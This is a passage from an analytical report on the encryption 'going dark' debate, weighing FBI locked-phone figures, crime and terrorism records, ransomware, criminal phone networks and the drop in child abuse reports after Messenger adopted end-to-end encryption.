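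In May 2018 The Washington Post reported that the FBI had overcounted the phones. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and one internal estimate was about 1,200. The FBI blamed programming errors. It had combined three databases, so the same phone could appear more than once, and a test of the method in April 2016 had missed the flaw. Marc Rotenberg, the president of EPIC, said the error cast doubt on the FBI's other claims about electronic surveillance.

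The corrected range is close to the rate of about 1,000 locked phones a year that the FBI had reported in 2016, so the number had probably risen little while officials were describing an emergency. The FBI had overstated the number by a factor of four to eight. The claim that more than half of all devices were locked must also have been wrong, but nobody outside the FBI can correct it without knowing whether the total also contained duplicates.

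Officials expected a recount to take weeks. More than eight years later, the FBI does not appear to have published a corrected figure. The error may have been an honest mistake, but it went unnoticed for at least a year while it supported the bureau's case, and a sevenfold rise should have prompted someone to check. Locked phones could still have been a significant problem. Even 1,200 a year is a substantial number for one agency, and state and local police handle most American criminal cases.

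### The San Bernardino phone

The locked phone that received the most attention was a work phone that the county health department had issued to Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the two San Bernardino attackers. The attackers had destroyed their personal phones, which suggests that they expected those to be more revealing. The FBI already had the work phone's backups from Apple's cloud, but the last one dated from 19 October 2015, about six weeks before the attack. Investigators could easily have obtained newer data by taking the phone to a familiar wireless network and letting it back itself up, but shortly after the attack the county had reset the cloud account's password at the FBI's request, which made this impossible. Comey later admitted that the reset was a mistake.

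The software the government wanted from Apple would have removed the limit on wrong passcode guesses and the growing delays between them, and let a computer enter the guesses. According to Apple's security guide, one guess takes about 80 milliseconds. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so the FBI could have tried them all in about 13 minutes.

On 28 March 2016, nearly four months after the attack, the government announced that it had got into the phone and no longer needed Apple's help. Comey hinted that the FBI had paid more than $1.3 million, and Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that an Australian company, Azimuth Security, had unlocked it.

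In April, FBI officials told reporters they had so far found nothing of real significance on the phone and no contact with other extremists, though they considered it useful to rule out a wider plot. The FBI had taken Apple to court over the phone, and it could not have known what the phone held without looking.

The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that FBI officials had not misled Congress when they said they could not open the phone, but that the bureau's technical units had communicated badly. The head of one unit knew that an outside company was close to finding a way into the phone, but began asking for help only days before the government went to court.

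### The price of a workaround

*Encryption Workarounds* (2018), by the law professor Orin Kerr and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, describes six ways police can get around encryption. They can find the key, guess it, compel the suspect to reveal it, exploit a flaw in the encryption, read the data while the device is in use, or find another copy. Whether they can compel a suspect depends on the country. A British suspect who refuses can face two years in prison, or five in cases of terrorism or child abuse. American courts disagree about whether a suspect has to give up a passcode.

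Companies such as Cellebrite in Israel and Grayshift in the United States sell devices that get around a phone's limits on guessing the passcode. In 2018 Grayshift charged $15,000 for a version limited to 300 uses and $30,000 for one without a limit. The phone's own chip still has to check each guess, so longer passcodes take longer to guess. At the speed an iPhone checks guesses, trying every six-digit passcode takes about 22 hours, while trying every combination of six lower-case letters and digits takes about five and a half years. Manufacturers also try to block these devices. In 2018 Apple began cutting off data through the charging port when a phone had been locked for an hour, which stopped many of the devices from working until their makers found another flaw.

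Rich police agencies can deal with encryption better than poor ones. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office built a $10 million laboratory, but by early 2020 it could open only about half of the locked phones it received. Few of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States could afford anything similar. Upturn found that more than 2,000 had bought phone-extraction tools, and smaller agencies often send phones to a neighbouring department or a state laboratory and wait. Vance was therefore right that encryption would hinder local police more than the FBI.

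Copies held by companies are easier to get. An FBI guide from January 2021, which Rolling Stone published that November, listed what each messaging service could supply. Apple could hand over iMessage content if the user backed up the phone to iCloud, because the backup included the key. WhatsApp could supply metadata on who was messaging whom, with updates every 15 minutes, but no message content. Signal could supply only when a user registered and the date they last connected.

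Users can keep police from reading their cloud backups, though few seem to. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to encrypt all backups end to end after the FBI objected. Apple introduced this encryption as an option in late 2022 and later withdrew it in Britain. A suspect who turns it on, or who turns backups off and sets messages to delete themselves, leaves police with metadata and whatever they can find on the phone.

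Police can also hack a phone remotely, which can reveal messages before the phone encrypts them. This is expensive, mostly limited to national agencies, and stops working when the manufacturer fixes the flaw it relies on. European police have gone further and infiltrated whole phone networks that criminals used.

Some evidence suggests that police had bigger problems with digital evidence than encryption. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed American police for *Low-Hanging Fruit* (2018). Respondents most often complained that they did not know which company held the data they needed, or could not get it from the company. Much of that data was not encrypted, so better training would have produced more evidence than a new law on access. However, the survey collected officers' opinions in 2018, when police could still read more than nine in ten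 wiretaps.

### "Don't Panic" and the five kinds of end

The best-known forecast of how all these routes would develop is *Don't Panic*, which Harvard's Berkman Center published on 1 February 2016, two weeks before a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock the San Bernardino phone. The center had convened security experts, civil libertarians and former officials, including Matthew Olsen, a former NSA general counsel. They accepted that encryption would close some channels to investigators but rejected the metaphor of "going dark". They predicted that companies would not adopt end-to-end encryption everywhere, because many earn money from their users' data. They also expected metadata to stay mostly unencrypted, and networked devices such as televisions, cars and toys to open new channels for surveillance.

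"Don't Panic", a February 2016 report from Harvard's Berkman Center, predicted that most companies would not adopt end-to-end encryption because they needed access to user data for revenue and product features. This proved wrong for messaging about two months later, when WhatsApp finished its switch to end-to-end encryption, and Facebook followed with Messenger in December 2023. The prediction has held up for email, shared documents and most cloud storage, for the reason the report gave. The report also predicted that most metadata would stay unencrypted, and it has, with Signal the main exception. Networked devices, which the report expected to open new channels for surveillance, have helped in some cases, but the evidence they provide is unpredictable. Arkansas prosecutors obtained recordings from an Amazon Echo speaker in a murder case in 2017 and dropped the charge later that year.

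*Don't Panic* gave no numbers and offered reassurance about surveillance as a whole, so the wiretap figures do not refute it. But other surveillance data seldom shows what suspects told each other, an objection Comey had raised about metadata, and the group underestimated how quickly evidence of those conversations would become unavailable.

In *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later* (2026), Peter Swire and co-authors argue that the "golden age of surveillance" continues despite end-to-end encryption, according to the abstract that Schneier posted. Their main new point is that people use "end-to-end encryption" to mean five technically different arrangements, many of which allow lawful access to the content. A reader's comment under the post lists the five.

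| Arrangement | Where police could get the content |
|---|---|
| True end-to-end encryption | Only from the phones at either end |
| Cloud backup | From the company that stores the copy, if it holds the key |
| Software as a service | From the service provider, if one "end" is its server |
| On-device scanning | From software that checks messages before encryption |
| Ghost protocol | From a hidden extra participant whom the provider adds to the chat |

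People already use products that work in the first three ways, while the last two would require a provider to build something for the authorities. Officials at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, suggested the ghost protocol in 2018, but neither it nor compulsory scanning of encrypted messages has become general practice. So the practical question for police in 2026 is how many suspects use the first arrangement without a backup that a company can read.

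Wiretap figures cannot show whether encryption stopped an investigation, because a wiretap captures messages in transit and not backups. Police may fail to read messages from a wiretap but later read them from a cloud copy. However, the paper's earlier version relied partly on the wiretap statistics for 2010, and that evidence now points the other way. Police may well still have more data than in 1990, but the support for that claim now has to come from location records, cloud copies and other data from companies. No official statistics track how often such data make up for messages that police cannot read.

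## Whether crime and terrorism got worse

National crime statistics partly test Freeh's prediction that encryption would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism, but they leave out most drug dealing, fraud, hacking and online child abuse.

### Crime rates and solved murders

Violent crime in the United States peaked in 1991 and was already falling when Freeh spoke. Police count a murder as cleared when they arrest a suspect, or identify the killer but cannot make an arrest, for example because the killer is dead.

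| Year | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Murders per 100,000 people | Murders cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 758 | 9.8 | 67% |
| 1999 | 523 | 5.7 | 67.5% |
| 2009 | 430 | 5.0 | 66.5% |
| 2014 | 372 | 4.4 | 64.5% |
| 2019 | 369 | 5.0 | About 60% |
| 2022 | 390 | 6.6 | About 50% |
| 2025 | 328 | 4.1 | 66.5% |

The crime rates from 2009 on come from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Most of the clearance rates come from the crime analyst Jeff Asher's *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, and the 2025 figure is a near-final estimate. A wider definition of rape has added about 10 to the violent crime rate since 2013, so the rate has really fallen slightly more than the table shows.

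Murder became more common between 2014 and 2016, just as Apple and WhatsApp were switching on strong encryption for everyone, and it jumped in 2020. By 2021 police were clearing only about half of murders. For several years these trends seemed to support the officials, but both then reversed, even though the share of wiretaps that police could not read kept rising. The 2025 murder rate matched those of 1955 and 1956, the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936, and murders fell by another 23% in the first half of 2026. If encryption had been the main cause of the earlier rise in murders and the low clearance rate, its continued spread should have prevented this recovery. Robbery also halved between 2014 and 2025, but aggravated assault was slightly more common in 2025 than in 2014.

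Asher attributes the recovery in clearances partly to the fall in murders, which leaves detectives with fewer cases, and partly to a drop in the share of murders that are shootings, which are harder to solve. Big cities account for most of the improvement. Philadelphia police cleared half of homicides or fewer from 2015 to 2022, but between 86% and 91% in 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) credits better crime-solving technology with part of the change. Police can use cameras, number-plate readers and phone records to identify a killer without reading the killer's messages.

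England and Wales had a similar fall in violence but a much worse record of solving crime. A national survey, which includes crimes people didn't report to the police, found more than four million violent incidents in 1995 and about one million a year recently. The homicide rate fell from about 1.5 per 100,000 people in the early 2000s to 0.9 in 2014–15, rose to 1.2 in 2017–18 and was back to about 0.95 in the year to March 2024. But the share of all recorded crimes that led to a charge dropped from about 16% in the year to March 2015 to under 6% seven years later.

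That drop coincided with the spread of default encryption, and a police chief could reasonably cite it as evidence of harm. Other explanations are at least as good. Police forces had lost about 20,000 officers since 2010 and had begun to record many minor assaults that they used to ignore. Digital evidence did become a bottleneck, but in 2022 inspectors blamed a backlog of more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination, which points to a shortage of staff and equipment more than to unbreakable encryption.

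### How large the effect could have been

Falling crime does not refute the officials' forecast, because many other things changed at the same time. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why are homicides declining across the United States* (2026) finds no single cause for the recent drop in killings. Experts interviewed for it suggested that federal money for cities, more focused policing and community programmes contributed. No one can observe how much those factors would have reduced killings without strong encryption.

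The trend does limit how large the harm can plausibly have been. If encryption had doubled the number of murders, the 2025 rate without it would have been about 2 per 100,000, half the lowest ever recorded, which is very unlikely. If encryption had instead raised murders by 10%, it would have been responsible for nearly 1,300 of the roughly 14,000 murders in the United States in 2025. An increase of that size could easily go unnoticed in the national figures, since the murder rate fell by 18.5% in that year alone.

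The same reasoning applies to the clearance rate, the share of murders police solve. On one reading of Denning's 1994 warning, encryption would lower that rate by at least five percentage points within ten years of most phones encrypting by default. That happened by 2025 only if police would have cleared at least 71.5% of murders without strong encryption, a rate the country last reached in the mid-1980s. Philadelphia's results suggest this is possible, but nothing in the national record points to it. "Devastate" implies a much larger drop than five points, which does not fit a year in which police solved murders at about the highest rate since 1999.

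Drug deaths are the strongest evidence for the officials' forecast, but their rise does not confirm it, just as the fall in murders does not refute it. The FBI had said that the war on drugs would be substantially lost without wiretaps. Overdose deaths in the United States rose from about 17,000 in 1999 to about 108,000 in 2022, before falling to roughly 80,000 in 2024. But they had already reached 47,000 in 2014, before Apple's change could have had an effect, and the main causes of the rise were the overprescription of opioid painkillers and then cheap fentanyl.

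### What inquiries into terrorist attacks found

Terrorist attacks are rare enough that investigators can examine each one. In the known cases of the 1990s, the authorities usually got past the encryption. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) describes how Japanese police found a key on a floppy disk and used it to decrypt the records of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The files included plans to use weapons of mass destruction in Japan and the United States. Those plans might have stayed secret if the cult had hidden the key better.

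The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not attribute the main failures to encryption. The CIA knew that two of the future hijackers were linked to al-Qaeda but did not put them on a watchlist in time. FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had been learning to fly, but headquarters doubted that they had grounds for a warrant. The plotters used code words for their targets in e-mails, and no key escrow system would have revealed what those words meant.

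French members of parliament who investigated the 2015 attacks in Paris also concentrated on intelligence failures, since the authorities had already come across the attackers. On the night of 13 November, when gunmen and bombers killed 130 people, one team of attackers sent an ordinary text message to say it was starting. The same phone had Telegram, an app with an encrypted chat option, so investigators could not be sure what else the attackers had said. The Islamic State group, which organised the attacks, had adopted Telegram early, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's *How terrorists use encryption*.

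In the clearest official finding that reading a message might have saved a life, the message was not end-to-end encrypted. Two extremists murdered Lee Rigby, a British soldier, in London in May 2013. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that one of them, Michael Adebowale, had told an extremist abroad months earlier that he wanted to kill a soldier. City A.M.'s *Facebook accused in report on terrorist murder of Lee Rigby* names Facebook as the company that carried the exchange. The committee wrote that there was a "significant possibility that MI5 would have been able to prevent the attack" if it had had access to the exchange.

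The committee also concluded that MI5, the domestic security service, could not have prevented the murder with what it knew at the time. The killers had appeared in seven investigations, and the Open Rights Group objected in *Lee Rigby murder should not be used as excuse for an increase* that the committee had blamed the company more harshly than the agencies that had mishandled some of them. The campaigners have a point about blame, but the Facebook exchange still supports Comey's argument that content can reveal what metadata cannot. Nobody at Facebook read the exchange, although the company had access to it, and end-to-end encryption would have removed that access.

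Encryption mattered in two American attacks. In May 2015 two gunmen opened fire outside an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas, and police shot them dead. Comey told senators that one of them had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas that morning, and that the FBI could not read them. The FBI already knew about this man and had warned the local police a few hours before the attack, so it might have learned from the messages when and where he would strike, but their content is still unknown.

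In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three American sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI took more than four months to get into his two iPhones. In May 2020 it announced that he had planned the attack over several years and had been in touch with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen until the night before. Attorney General William Barr said the discovery had already helped an operation against one of the attacker's contacts there. Encryption delayed the investigation while possible accomplices were still at large, which is the danger Denning and Baugh had described in Yousef's case. The case does not show that access to the phones would have stopped the shooting, since the FBI had no reason to search them beforehand.

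Successful attacks are also a biased sample. Agencies rarely publish accounts of plots they nearly missed, and secret files may contain worse examples than Garland. On the public record, though, the authorities' failure to pursue known suspects explains the attacks better than their inability to read messages does.

### Ransomware

Strong encryption did make possible one large new kind of crime, the ransomware attack, in which criminals use malicious software to encrypt a victim's files so that they can sell the victim the key. This crime has little to do with hiding evidence.

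An early attempt at ransomware, the AIDS Information Trojan of 1989, scrambled victims' disks and demanded a licence fee. It failed because anyone who examined the program could extract the key. Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, showed how attackers could avoid this weakness with public-key cryptography, in which one key encrypts and a different, private key decrypts.

1. The attacker puts the public key in the malicious program and keeps the private key.
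2. On each computer the program invents a random key, encrypts the files with it and overwrites the originals.
3. It encrypts the random key with the public key, then deletes the readable copy.
4. The victim sends the attacker the encrypted key and the ransom, and gets the random key back.

A victim who studies all of the ransomware's code learns only the public key, which cannot decrypt the files. One victim's payment does not help others, because each computer has its own random key. Young and Yung proved that the attacker's advantage depends on limits to computing power. A victim who could try every key would not need the attacker, so the crime requires strong encryption.

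They built a working version for the Macintosh that took up less than seven kilobytes and finished its attack in 12 seconds. They also foresaw that attackers could demand electronic money. They recommended frequent backups and tight control over access to cryptographic tools. Backups were the better advice, because the test program carried its own ciphers and restricting access to the computer's own tools would not have stopped it.

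Denning had come close to the idea before them. In *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway*, dated December 1994, Denning (1995) wrote that employees might use encryption to "hold information for ransom". She was thinking of disgruntled staff, and spent far more of her argument on wiretaps. By 1999 she and Baugh knew of a few insiders who had tried such extortion, none successfully.

Young and Yung presented their paper while Washington was arguing about key escrow, but neither side argued from the threat of ransomware. In a later article, *Cryptovirology* (2017), they recall experts who insisted that the attack was no better than erasing a disk, or that no victim would ever pay. Attackers had lacked a way to collect the money until Bitcoin provided one, and from 2013 ransomware became a business.

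FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, counts ransom payments that banks and other firms report as suspicious. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) gives two totals for 2013 to 2021, $2.4 billion and $1.56 billion, and more than $2.1 billion for 2022 to 2024. Payments peaked at $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell to $734 million in 2024, after police disrupted two of the largest gangs. These figures include attempted payments and exclude unreported ones. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Chainalysis, a company that traces payments through public cryptocurrency records, put the total at $892 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025. It expected the 2025 total to rise to $900 million as it identified more payments.

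Ransoms are only a small part of the cost. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times the ransom payments Chainalysis traced to all ransomware gangs in 2025. A record low 28% of victims paid that year, but the number of attacks that gangs claimed grew by half. Many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it, and this would work even if they encrypted nothing.

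### Phones made for criminals

Opponents of key escrow argued that serious criminals would get their own encryption regardless of the law. The businesses that sold encrypted phones to criminals are the best evidence for this. EncroChat charged about €1,000 for a handset and €1,500 for every six months of service, although WhatsApp was free. Users could wipe their phones by entering a special PIN, and the reseller could erase them remotely.

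French police began investigating EncroChat in 2017 after repeatedly finding its phones in raids on organised crime. They discovered that the company ran its servers in France, and in 2020 they used a technical device to get around the encryption. Police analysed more than 115 million conversations among an estimated 60,000 users. By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, including 197 of high-value targets, and the seizure or freezing of almost €900 million, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023).

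Sky ECC, a rival to EncroChat with about 170,000 users, came next. Belgian police arrested 48 people on the first day of raids in March 2021, and prosecutors in several countries have since used its messages to build large drug cases. There is no combined arrest total like the one for EncroChat.

The third network, ANOM, belonged to the FBI. After police closed an earlier supplier in 2018, an informant who was developing a new encrypted phone offered it to the bureau, which worked with Australian police to spread it among criminals. Each message secretly carried a key that let the authorities decrypt it. By June 2021, when police announced more than 800 arrests, ANOM had supplied about 12,000 devices. In effect it was a key escrow system, and criminals who would have refused a Clipper phone bought this one because they didn't know the authorities could read their messages.

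Some users moved from one network to the next, so adding the three figures would count them more than once. The figures still show that at least tens of thousands of people preferred a specialist product to free, strong encryption. This fits the opponents' forecast about organised crime, and Denning and Baugh had themselves found Dutch gangs hiring hackers for encryption in the 1990s. The figures don't show what most offenders do, and the locked iPhones in Manhattan's evidence room suggest that many use whatever comes with the phone.

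The EncroChat case also gives some support to the police claim that unreadable messages conceal preventable violence. According to ASIS International, Dutch police said that reading EncroChat messages had stopped dozens of crimes, including planned killings and torture. Police chose the examples, and nobody can verify how many of the plans would have gone ahead, but few other sources show what was in messages that police had been unable to read.

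Encryption also supports drug markets on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through software that hides their location. These markets still take payment mostly in bitcoin, according to Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, and bitcoin's public ledger helps investigators follow the money. The FBI shut down the first large one, Silk Road, in 2013 by identifying its owner and seizing his laptop while it was unlocked.

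### Which harms an access mandate would have prevented

A law requiring technology companies to build in exceptional access would have affected these harms very differently.

| Harm | Who supplied the encryption | Likely effect of a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | The attacker | None, because the attacker would not hand over a spare key |
| Criminal phone networks | Firms serving criminals | Small, because police would still have had to find the firm and force it to comply |
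| Dark-web markets | Free software, maintained openly | Small, because anyone can run a version without access |
| Pensacola attacker's phones | Apple | Months saved after the attack |
| Evidence on an ordinary suspect's phone | Apple or Google | Access in many cases |

Police found other ways to help ransomware victims. In 2022 the FBI secretly broke into the servers of a gang called Hive, and over the following months it gave victims decryption keys that saved them about $130 million in ransoms.

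In the Rigby case, a law requiring Facebook to look for threats and report them might have helped. Requiring it to keep a spare decryption key would have added nothing in 2013, because Facebook could already read the messages. Such a key would matter now if the same conversation took place on Messenger, which encrypts private chats end to end.

A law guaranteeing access could not stop a determined terrorist from installing a foreign app, but it could change what comes with nearly every phone sold in the United States. A study group of security specialists and lawyers therefore went too far when it argued that any attempt by Congress to guarantee access was "doomed to failure" because foreign suppliers do not have to obey American courts (Center for Advanced Studies on Terrorism, 2016). A mandate would have done most against careless offenders, including some violent ones, and least against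 the organised criminals and terrorists whom officials cited most often. Its benefit would have depended on how many careless offenders learned to switch to foreign apps. The EncroChat figures are no guide to that number, because EncroChat's customers had already gone looking for something more secure.

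## What happened to child abuse reports after Messenger was encrypted

Facebook Messenger is the best test in the encryption dispute, because a child protection group, British police and staff at Meta, which owns Messenger, all gave numerical estimates of the harm in advance. In December 2023 Meta began turning on end-to-end encryption by default for personal chats on Messenger. Until then it had scanned those chats for images of child sexual abuse.

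### How a report reaches the police

Companies compare the pictures that pass through their servers with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and use AI to find uncatalogued ones. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, keeps one list of fingerprints. Its analysts check an image at least three times before adding it, and by the end of 2025 it was sharing 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

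American law does not require companies to scan for abuse material. But they must report any they become aware of to NCMEC's CyberTipline, according to the 2024 study *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*. NCMEC tries to establish where the offence happened and passes the report to police there. In 2025, 77% of reports concerned users outside the United States, so police around the world rely on what American companies detect.

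End-to-end encryption breaks the first step, because the fingerprint of a scrambled picture matches nothing on the list. The company can still scan profile photos and public posts, and read messages that someone in the chat reports. Scanning on the user's phone would restore the check, but Meta did not adopt it.

Meta's decision mattered because the company had reported far more than anyone else. In 2022 it sent more than 27 million reports, 85% of the total, according to the Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), a ruling in Nevada's lawsuit over Messenger.

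### The forecasts

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the encryption plan in 2019. That October, NCMEC estimated in *Statement of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children* (2019) that if companies adopted end-to-end encryption without a way to safeguard children, "more than half of its CyberTipline reports will vanish".

Britain's National Crime Agency gave higher figures. Early in 2024 it warned that the alerts it received through NCMEC could fall by 92%, according to the BBC's *Facebook encryption risks children's safety, National Crime Agency warns*. That April, the agency's *European police chiefs call for end-to-end encryption roll out to include public* estimated that UK police would lose 92% of reports from Facebook and 85% from Instagram. The rollout had begun by then, but the 2024 figures would not be published for another year.

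Meta's internal estimates became public in 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Staff calculated in a February 2019 briefing document that encrypting Messenger would have cut the previous year's reports by 65%, from 18.4 million to 6.4 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Unsealed Court Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse* (2026). NCMEC received close to 18.4 million reports from all companies in 2018, so the estimate may cover every company's reports, not just Meta's. A later version listed cases in which Meta could not have alerted the police with encryption in place: 600 of child exploitation, 1,454 of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), 152 of terrorism and nine threatened school shootings.

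The head of content policy, Monika Bickert, wrote at the time that "we are about to do a bad thing as a company", according to Paul and Horwitz (2026), in *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*. In 2023, shortly before the rollout, employees warned that 7.5 million reports a year from Messenger could disappear, a smaller estimate than the one from 2019. IBTimes UK credits the 7.5 million figure to CNBC's reporting on the documents.

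In public, Meta predicted only that it would go on sending police more reports than its peers did.

### Reports, incidents and bundling

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. More than half of that fall came from a change in counting. In 2024 NCMEC began letting large platforms "bundle" related reports, so if a thousand people share the same viral video, the company can send one report listing all of them instead of a thousand separate reports (NCMEC, 2025). Without bundling, NCMEC counted 29.2 million incidents for 2024, NZ Herald reported.

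On that measure the fall was 7 million, or 19%, so bundling explains about 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop in reports. Facebook told the newspaper that bundling had "contributed significantly to the drop", which is true but doesn't explain the other 7 million. NCMEC's policy summary *Briefly* calls Facebook's encryption the "likeliest factor" in that remaining fall. Meta accounted for 6.9 million of it, according to IBTimes UK.

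| Forecast | Predicted loss | Closest measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta staff, 2019 | 65% of reports | 19% fewer incidents from all companies |
| NCMEC, 2019 | More than half of all reports | 19% fewer incidents from all companies |
| Meta staff, 2023 | 7.5 million reports a year | 6.9 million fewer incidents from Meta |
| National Crime Agency, 2024 | 92% of UK reports from Facebook | About 39% fewer incidents worldwide, if Meta's whole fall came from Facebook |
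| National Crime Agency, 2024 | 85% of UK reports from Instagram | None, because Instagram never encrypted chats by default |

The employees' 2023 estimate was the most accurate, off by 8%. They had the best data and were predicting just one year ahead. Some of the accuracy may be luck, because the 6.9 million drop in reports covers all of Meta's services and all causes. The rollout also took months, so Meta was still scanning some Messenger chats in 2024.

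NCMEC correctly predicted that reports would fall but overestimated the drop. This is true even if the comparison allows for growth. Reports had doubled between 2018 and 2023, and at that pace would have reached about 41 million in 2024. The 29.2 million incidents are about 30% below that. The condition for NCMEC's forecast was only partly met, though. Meta had also planned to encrypt private messages on Instagram, which supplied 11.4 million reports in 2023.

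The British figure of 92% is the hardest to check. Facebook sent 17.8 million reports worldwide in 2023. Even if all of Meta's fall came from Facebook, Facebook's reports fell by about 39%, so Britain would have to be very unusual to have lost 92%. But the agency counted only reports that reached UK police, and the number of reports about Britain had already varied widely before Messenger was encrypted, from about 98,000 in 2021 to 317,000 in 2022 and 179,000 in 2023.

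Company totals also change a lot for reasons other than encryption. Facebook's reports had already dropped by 16% in 2023, while Instagram's more than doubled. In 2024, reports from X, Google, Discord and Microsoft fell by 20%, according to NZ Herald, and encryption probably doesn't explain most of that drop. Still, the timing fits encryption. Referrals about abuse images fell by about 24% from the first half of 2024 to the second, as Messenger's rollout progressed, according to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*, though companies were also adopting bundling in those months. Encryption probably caused most of Meta's fall, but the exact share is unknown.

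The total for 2025 was 21.3 million reports, slightly more than in 2024 but 41% below 2023. Reports of the online enticement of children rose by about 860,000, more than the whole increase in the total, after the REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report it. The 2025 total also includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon about images found in AI training data, which gave police nothing to act on. Other reports therefore probably fell again, so the rise in the total was not a recovery.

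### What the missing reports were worth

A fall in reports does not show whether abuse rose or fell. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its counts measure only reporting, and are not a measure of how common a crime is or a proxy for the number of abused children. For example, enticement reports rose from roughly 190,000 in 2023 to 1.4 million in 2025, largely because the law changed.

Many reports concern the same material. Of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025, 48% were unique, and of the 26.3 million videos, 28% were. Meta said in 2021 that copies of six videos made up more than half of the abuse material it had reported over two months. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told the Nevada court that a large number of reports showed no sign that the sender had a sexual interest in children. Losing a report about one more person forwarding a widely shared video harms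 police work much less than losing a report about a man who is grooming a child.

Police have also complained about the reports they did get. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's unit on internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". Officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports, because nobody at Meta had looked at the contents.

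NCMEC's own figures are less bleak. In 2025 it classed 18.8 million reports as referrals, meaning the company had given police enough to work with, and 4.5 million as informational, because they lacked detail or concerned viral images. But a referral only gives police a starting point. More than 10% of reports from companies contained too little information to show where the offence had happened. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to technology companies in 2026 to complain about reports with too little detail, according to The Washington Times (2026). Testifying in New Mexico that May, an executive of a child protection organisation blamed both encryption and "ongoing quality issues" at Meta (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told*).

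NCMEC marked about 53,000 of the 2025 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. If the 7 million incidents missing in 2024 had contained urgent cases at that rate, police would have lost about 17,000 urgent cases. The loss was far smaller if most of the missing incidents were repeat shares of old videos. It could also have been larger, since adults groom children in private chats, which may have held more than their share of the serious cases. No published figure shows how many urgent cases were lost.

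Arrests and rescues would be a better measure of harm than reports. The National Crime Agency said in April 2024 that reports from technology companies had contributed to UK police safeguarding around 1,200 children and arresting around 800 suspects every month. The 92% does not imply that encryption would leave about 1,100 of those children unprotected each month, because the monthly figures cover all companies and "contributed to" allows for cases that police would have solved anyway. The agency does not appear to have published monthly arrests and rescues by the company whose report led to them, before or after the change, and without that breakdown nobody can test its most important claim.

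The evidence from Nevada is more detailed but also inconclusive. Anthony Gonzales, an investigator for the state's attorney general, testified in March 2024 that Nevada had received fewer reports from Meta since the rollout began. He said that without the content of messages police often could not arrest suspects promptly or identify other victims, and that investigations took at least two weeks longer. But only about 721 of the 6,773 tips that southern Nevada's task force received in a year, or 11%, concerned Meta, although Meta was sending most of the world's reports. The judge called the state's evidence compelling but ruled that the state had not yet shown that Meta had actually impaired police work.

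### When Europe stopped the scanning

A change in EU law tested how scanning affects reports when encryption stays the same. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which left companies without legal permission to scan private messages voluntarily. According to NCMEC, reports about EU countries were down about 58% until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption.

This is the best support for NCMEC's 2019 forecast, because it shows that more than half of reports can depend on scanning private messages. Reports fell much more than they did after Messenger's change, probably because the rules covered many services at once, while Meta encrypted one service over several months. In 2024 Meta still acted on around 1.5 million pieces of abuse material in private messages on Messenger and Instagram involving EU users, according to Meta (2025). Users appealed about 76,900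 of those decisions, and Meta reversed about 1,800.

The EU lapse also hindered police less than encryption does. Companies stopped looking for abuse, but they still had the messages and could hand them over to an officer with a court order, which Meta cannot do with an encrypted chat.

The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, and companies again lost permission to scan. On 23 July the Council of the EU announced that the exemption would return under the stopgap that runs until April 2028. NCMEC publishes its country figures in half-years, and companies had permission to scan for three months of the first half of 2026. A second 58% drop after the exemption expired would therefore appear in that half's figures as a fall of only about 29%.

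### Meta's defence and Instagram's reversal

Meta mainly replies that preventing contact between adults and children protects children better than detecting images afterwards. Davis testified that Meta had stopped adults over 19 from messaging minors they did not know, and that it used about 60 signals, such as an adult trying to befriend many unconnected children, to restrict suspicious accounts. She also argued that encryption protects teenagers, because a hacker cannot steal an intimate photo from their chats and use it for blackmail.

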